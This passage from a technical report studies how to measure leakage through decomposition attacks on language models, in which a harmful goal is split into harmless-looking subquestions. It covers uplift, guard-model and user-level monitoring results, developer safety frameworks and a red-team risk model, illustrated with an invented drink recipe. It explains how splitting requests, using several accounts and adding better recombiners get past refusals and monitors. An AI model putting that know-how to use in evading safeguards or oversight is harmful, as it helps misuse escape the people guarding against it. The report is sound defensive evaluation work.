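To calculate IIL, the evaluator has to know the right answer. This is easy for a multiple-choice question with a key, but many harmful goals have no single answer. Glukhov and colleagues' definition allows for a set of forbidden answers, such as every text that contains working malware, but nobody could list that set or measure an attacker's belief in each of its members. Pairwise ratings like those Liao and colleagues collected avoid the problem, because a judge can compare two outputs without an answer key.

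*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) proposes maximal g-leakage, an information-theoretic measure that takes the worst case over everything about the secret that an adversary might want to guess. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to predict the attacker's question, but still needs to know how likely each set of answers is for every possible secret. That requirement is realistic for a database but much less so for an open-ended project.

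*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) avoids the difficulty by using a game in which a model has a hidden context, such as a private document, and an adversary tries to infer the answer to a yes-or-no question about it from the model's harmless replies. The evaluator supplies the context, so the right answer is always available. The same design would work for a decomposition attack on an invented secret, such as a made-up recipe, though the results might not carry over to real hazards.

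### Overconfident attackers

The probability a language model gives an answer may not match how often that answer is right. Suppose two attackers start every question with a probability of 0.25 on each of four options, and both end up choosing the right answer 60% of the time. The calibrated attacker gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.6, and the overconfident one gives it 0.9. Each divides the rest equally among the other three options.

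| Measure | Calibrated attacker | Overconfident attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 60% |
| Average IIL (nats) | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Average log ratio (nats) | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Average change in belief | 0.16 | 0.30 |

IIL more than doubles even though the overconfident attacker knows no more, because weighting by final belief magnifies confident successes and nearly erases confident mistakes. The plain difference in belief has the same fault, but milder. The unweighted log ratio penalises overconfidence severely, but it cannot distinguish between the two attackers that led Glukhov and colleagues to add the weight.

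Overconfidence could therefore account for part of a difference in IIL between two models an attacker might use, or between two attacks that leave the same model with different levels of confidence. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the model's stated probabilities with how often its answers are correct, and by reporting correct answers alongside leakage. In the published version of their study, Glukhov and colleagues report how often the attack turned a wrong answer into a right one. Decomposition outperformed PAIR on that measure too, which overconfidence alone could not have caused.

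### Which attacker to assume

Decomposition leaked 0.95 with Mistral 7B as the attacker's model and 0.59 with Llama 3.1 8B, on the same biology questions and against the same target model, so the result depends on the attacker's model as well as the target. Glukhov and colleagues warn that attackers' models are hard to compare because they differ in ability and begin with different beliefs. An expert whose confidence in the correct answer rises from 0.9 to 1 has an IIL of only 0.11 nats, while a novice who goes from 0.1 to 0.9 has an IIL of 1.98 nats, even though the expert ends up knowing more.

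The attacker's skill also matters. Many of the decomposition attempts failed because the attacker's model wrote poor subquestions, and the researchers expect later models to do better.

The game in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* has an optimal adversary, who infers as much as the replies allow. A low score against this adversary suggests that any weaker one would also infer little. This standard makes sense for private information that exists nowhere else, but not for public but difficult knowledge, because an optimal adversary would not need the target model to obtain it. Even for private data the standard may be too strict, and *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* points out that privacy guarantees often overestimate what an adversary knows.

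The attacker's beliefs may also be wrong before the attack begins. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone propose a guessing-based measure that allows for side information that is inaccurate, misleading or out of date. This would cover a decomposition attacker who starts with an old recipe and trusts it too much. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, count the bits each query reveals about a target property and find that attackers who see more of a model's output need far fewer queries.

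No single attacker is right for every purpose, so a report of a leakage score should specify the assumed attacker's model, starting beliefs, number of questions and any other sources of information. Testing several attackers on the same target model would show how much the score depends on the choice of attacker.

### Knowing and doing

A rival who is certain of the recipe can still spoil the drink. In the sugar example, the narrower range raised the rival's chance of choosing the right amount from 0.05 to 0.50. If the rival brews a known recipe correctly only 60% of the time, the chance of a good drink rises from 0.03 to 0.30, and the leakage is 0.27 instead of 0.45. A gain function can include this 60% success rate, but the evaluator has to measure it by watching people brew, because it cannot be calculated from the answers.

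The target model's answers may also leak practical skill, such as how to mix the ingredients. That help would raise the 60% without changing the rival's belief about the sugar content, so IIL for a question about sugar would not measure it at all. To include it, the evaluator would need a gain function for the whole task and evidence of how often people with such help succeed.

Each question in the experiment by Glukhov and colleagues tests one fact, and the researchers treat knowing the correct answer as forbidden for the purpose of measurement. They note that experts did not consider the questions and answers in WMDP explicitly dangerous. The leakage figures show that an attacker can learn filtered facts from a filtered model, but they do not measure how much closer those facts bring anyone to causing harm.

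## Matching the measure to the decision

A developer may need to decide whether a safeguard responds as designed, whether to release a model, which of two defences to use, or whether to stop a particular user. Each decision depends on a different part of the attack, so each needs a different measure.

### Whether a safeguard responds as designed

The fragment compliance rate suits this decision, as long as the evaluator compares it with what the designers intended. If a company trains its assistant to refuse questions about a drink's acidity, the evaluator can ask about acidity in many wordings and count the refusals. If a safeguard permits general guidance, a judge also has to check what each reply says.

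End-task success would be the wrong measure here. If a poor recombiner makes the right drink in only 5% of attempts, the developer might credit the low success rate to a safeguard that never refused anything. In DeCompBench, for example, most of the incomplete split tasks were incomplete for reasons unrelated to refusals.

A safeguard can also work as designed without stopping the attack. If it is meant to block openly harmful requests, it should let harmless-looking fragments through, and a compliance rate of 100% on those fragments shows a gap in the design rather than a malfunction.

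### Whether releasing a model adds risk

Deciding whether to release a model requires measuring uplift, which is how much the model adds to the rival's chance of success. A company that counted answered fragments instead would hold back Model A, which adds 0.03, and release Model B, which adds 0.64. If nobody can safely carry out the goal, the best substitute is to compare ratings of plans assembled with and without the model.

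The developer should also test the model without its safeguards, because a low score from the released version may reflect either inability or refusal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a kind of safety case for each possibility. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer can argue that the model cannot do the dangerous task (an inability safety case) or that safeguards will prevent misuse of a model that can (a control safety case).

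A failed decomposition attack can be evidence of inability or of control, depending on why it failed. If the target model answered every fragment but the answers were too poor to use, the failure is evidence of inability. If good answers were missing because the model refused, it is evidence of control. If the recombiner combined good answers badly, the failure supports neither argument, since another attacker may have a better recombiner.

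### Whether one defence is better than another

To compare two defences, an evaluator should hold fixed the target model, the goals and the attacker's resources, and measure how often the attacker completes the task. The defences should also refuse about the same share of innocent requests.

Suppose one filter blocks the two recipe facts that are in the public handbook, and another blocks only the amount of acid, which the rival cannot find elsewhere. The first filter refuses 40% of the fragments and the second 20%. A refusal count would rank the first filter higher, although it gives no protection because the rival can look up both facts in the handbook.

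If both tests use the same attacker, the baseline cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one success rate from the other, but it still affects the proportional improvement. If a defence lowers success from 60% to 45% and the baseline is 30%, success has fallen by a quarter but uplift has fallen by half.

Testing against the wrong attack can also mislead. Brown and colleagues measured how well a guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. They used the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The guard model scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on fragments. After training on a fifth of the prompts from each kind of attack, it scored 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on fragments. A developer who tested it only on jailbreaks would have overestimated how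 well it detects decomposition attacks. Even 0.76 may be too high, because a real defender would rarely have examples from the attacker's own method.

Comparing companies is harder because they use different tests. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them. It recommends that developers report both their results on shared benchmarks and how often their safeguards wrongly flag harmless prompts.

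### Whether a user's accumulated requests have become dangerous

A monitor on a live service has to judge one user's history, so an average success rate across test attacks is of little use. It should measure information leakage from all the answers that user has received, because scoring each answer separately could entirely miss the danger they pose together.

Leakage is hard to calculate for a live user because the monitor does not know the user's goal. A developer could estimate it for a fixed list of forbidden questions, but the estimate would miss any goal outside the list. A classifier that reads many requests together is easier to build.

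Brown and colleagues tested such a classifier. For each user, the system kept the prompts that looked most harmful on their own, up to 30, and a model then judged them as a group. The simulated histories contained between 10 and 400 prompts.

| Detector | AUC on single prompts | AUC on users |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, with extra training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The specially trained guard model was better than the larger general model at judging single prompts but worse at judging users. A developer who chose a detector by its score on single prompts would therefore have picked the worse one for judging users.

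The AUC does not show how many innocent users a detector would flag. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a detector catches 80% of attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of other users. Among a million users, it would flag 80 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. Detection in the experiment also got worse when harmful prompts made up a smaller share of a user's history, as they probably would in real use.

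If seven answers are enough to make the drink, flagging the user at the tenth request is too late. Evaluators should therefore report the share of attacks completed before the detector flagged anyone. They should also state how many accounts the attacker had. Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace every request to one user, but Kothamasu and colleagues object that an attacker might use several accounts or several models.

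### What developers and institutes use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats, so this threshold is based on uplift. Anthropic's expert panels for Claude Mythos 5 also rated uplift. A decomposition test measures only how much of the uplift an attacker can still get from the safeguarded model by splitting the goal.

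OpenAI's baseline for the High level is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Suppose the rival would have had a 0.10 chance of copying the drink with those tools and has a 0.30 chance with today's. Model B's uplift is then 0.84 over the 2021 baseline and 0.64 over today's. If other companies' models later raise the rival's chance to 0.90, Model B's uplift over the tools then available drops to 0.04, while its uplift over the 2021 baseline remains 0.84. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from drifting upwards, but it doesn't measure whether withholding one model would make much difference.

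Under the framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from models that other developers have already released at a later stage, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

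One way for a model with tools to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The level includes no comparison with a baseline, and this criterion is closer to an end-task success rate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, designates Astra as the company's first model at this level. A count of refusals could not have shown whether Astra had reached it, because refusals do not measure ability.

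OpenAI's capability tests use versions of its models that almost never refuse. Evidence about refusals belongs in a separate Safeguards Report, which lists the ways that severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, and how well those safeguards work. The framework suggests three claims that such a report could make about malicious users:

| Claim | Suitable evidence from a decomposition test |
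|---|---|
| Users cannot obtain the dangerous ability | Uplift from the safeguarded model stays low when attackers split their goals |
| Monitoring stops users in time | Few attackers finish before the monitor flags them |
| People with access will not misuse it | None, since the claim concerns who the users are |

The wording of the thresholds may change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and describes a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development.

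The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to start by stating what their safeguards must achieve, against whom, and under what assumptions. They should then describe the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute also wants third parties to gather or check some of the evidence.

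One of its sample requirements is that safeguards prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. This requirement concerns outcomes, so a high refusal rate would not show that a developer had met it. For a decomposition attack, the stated assumptions should cover the recombiner, the attacker's other sources and the number of accounts.

### From a safeguard test to a risk estimate

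Clymer and colleagues show how a hypothetical developer could turn safeguard tests into an estimate of expected harm. Their example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The conversion has six steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. A red team, whose members are paid to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain the answers. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model's answer without safeguards).
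3. The developer records how much time the red team needs for each number of fulfilled requests, and adds time for the accounts that an attacker would lose to bans. The result is E(r), the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.
4. Experts estimate how likely a novice is to succeed after t days without the model, and after t days with an unsafeguarded version.
5. The developer delays progress on the unsafeguarded curve by the extra time. If novices make Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, for the same chance of success.
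6. The developer averages the chance of success over the amounts of time that novices are willing to spend, then multiplies by the number of attempts a year and the damage from each success. Subtracting the same figure for a world without the model gives the added risk.

The method can cover decomposition attacks, because red team members may break a request into parts and combine material from any number of conversations.

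Suppose ten rivals a year try to copy the drink, and each success costs the company $1 million. Half of the rivals give up after 20 days and the other half after 60. With a model without safeguards, a rival's chance of success is 0.20 after 10 days, 0.40 after 20, 0.55 after 30 and 0.80 after 60. Each rival makes two requests a day.

If evading the safeguards takes half a day per request, each day of progress takes two days. A rival who spends 20 days therefore gets as far as one who spends 10 days with the unsafeguarded model. If splitting the requests cuts the evasion time to a tenth of a day, each day of progress takes 1.2 days. The last row of the table uses linear interpolation to estimate the missing points on the curve.

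| Situation | Chance after 20 days | Chance after 60 days | Expected loss per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.20 | 0.40 | $3.00m | |
| Model without safeguards | 0.40 | 0.80 | $6.00m | $3.00m |
| Safeguards, half a day per request | 0.20 | 0.55 | $3.75m | $0.75m |
| Safeguards, a tenth of a day per request | 0.33 | 0.72 | $5.25m | $2.25m |

If the company will accept at most $1 million of added loss, the model passes when the red team uses only the slow method but fails when it also tries splitting. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how effective the red team's best attack is.

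The test directly checks whether an attacker can obtain a useful answer to each request, but not whether the answers fit together or whether the attacker can carry them out. The experts estimate both of these in their curves for the chance of success, so the result can combine a precise measurement of evasion time with a rough guess about everything that follows.

The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. But splitting a task can make the answers worse as well as faster to obtain, and the grades measure that loss of quality only within each request. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

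One cautious choice in the example is to tell red team members the score of each submission, which lets them keep revising until it is high enough. Real attackers often lack this advantage. A stricter design would hide the correct answers and penalise wrong submissions, but it would stop working once the red team had learned the answers, which is likely if testing continues for months.

The hypothetical developer plans to keep testing and promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. In one simulation, a jailbreak that worked on every request appeared after release, and risk took three months to exceed the threshold, which left time to respond. A better recombiner could be harder to deal with, because the developer can train a model to resist a known jailbreak but cannot withdraw another company's openly available model. The developer would have to monitor users more closely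 or restrict access to its own model.

### What the measurements cost

The cheaper measures are also the ones furthest from the finished task.

| Measure | Main cost | Hazard | Repeat when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment compliance rate | Grading replies | Low, since nobody combines the answers | The target model, its safeguards or the attacker's questions change |
| Rating of assembled plans | Expert raters and comparison plans | A dangerous plan exists in writing | The recombiner also improves |
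| End-task success and uplift | Building tasks and running baselines | A dangerous product may exist | The recombiner or other available tools also improve |
| Information leakage | Finding correct answers and recording beliefs | Forbidden answers are collected in one place | The assumed attacker also improves |

Much of the expert time goes into making suitable tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues catalogued 335 actions an agent could take, wrote 101 task templates by hand and checked every finished task themselves. Brown and colleagues started with 4,800 candidate biology questions. Their agreement filter left 4,042, their refusal filter reduced those to 1,227, and their difficulty filter left 50. The filters ran automatically, but at that rate a developer who wanted 500 such questions might have to generate about 48,000.

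Question tests are comparatively cheap to run. With 50 questions, five repetitions of each and at most twelve calls to the target model per repetition, testing one attack takes at most 3,000 calls. Agent tests take longer, and permanent monitoring may cost more than either. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. That monitoring covers the activity of OpenAI's own models, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of monitoring customers.

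Evaluators can reduce the hazard by testing harmless substitutes, by restricting who sees the results, or by stopping before the answers are combined, but each precaution has drawbacks. Brown and colleagues release their questions only under controlled access, which makes independent checks harder. Clymer and colleagues note that the answers to substitute questions may be online, in which case a red team could find them without getting past any safeguard.

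Results soon go out of date because attackers' methods keep improving, so OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound. An evaluator who keeps the target model's answers can save money by giving them to a newer recombiner instead of asking the questions again. The stored answers need protection, however, and the evaluator still has to run the new recombiner without them to get a new baseline. The old answers are also no longer enough if attackers learn to ask better questions.

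### A report on every link

Suppose an evaluator tests a target model on 200 drink recipes, with five questions for each. The rival has the public handbook and one attempt per drink, and the evaluator uses the same recombiner with and without the target model. All the numbers are invented.

| Link | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 900 of 1,000 questions, including 60 partial refusals | 90% |
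| Correct | 810 of 900 answers | 90% |
| All necessary facts available, from the model or the handbook | 120 of 200 recipes | 60% |
| Combined correctly | 90 of those 120 recipes | 75% |
| Completed, with the right taste | 72 of those 90 drinks | 80% |
| End-task success | 72 of 200 drinks | 36% |
| Baseline, without the target model | 50 of 200 drinks | 25% |
| Uplift | 22 drinks | 11 points |

A reader who saw only the first row might expect almost every attack to work, but could not tell from the uplift alone why it was so small or whether it would stay so.

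Of the 128 failed attempts in the table, 80 had a necessary fact missing or incorrect, 30 failed because the recombiner made a mistake, and 18 failed because the rival spoiled the drink while making it. With a perfect recombiner, all 120 recipes with the necessary facts would reach the last stage. If 80% of them still worked, the rival would complete 96 drinks instead of 72. The target model would not have changed, so a developer should not treat the 11 points as a lasting property of the model. The perfect recombiner might also raise the baseline.

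The evaluator should also separate refusals from errors among the 80 drinks with a missing or incorrect fact. Suppose refusals account for 20 of them and wrong answers for the other 60. If the later stages worked at the same rates, removing every refusal would add 12 drinks, and correcting every wrong answer would add 36. Most of the protection would then come from the model's errors, which a later model may not make.

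Different figures would call for different responses. If refusals accounted for 70 of the 80 drinks, the developer would want to know whether a rival could get past the refusals by asking again. If the rival completed 72 drinks with the model and 70 without it, stricter refusals would inconvenience innocent users for almost no benefit.

The report should also show which drinks succeeded under each condition. Suppose the rival completed 44 drinks both with and without the model, 28 only with it and 6 only without it. The uplift is still 22 drinks, but the 6 completed only without the model show that its answers sometimes harmed the rival's attempt. Comparing the results drink by drink also narrows the 95% interval for the uplift to about 5 to 17 points, from about 2 to 20 when the two sets of results are treated as unrelated.
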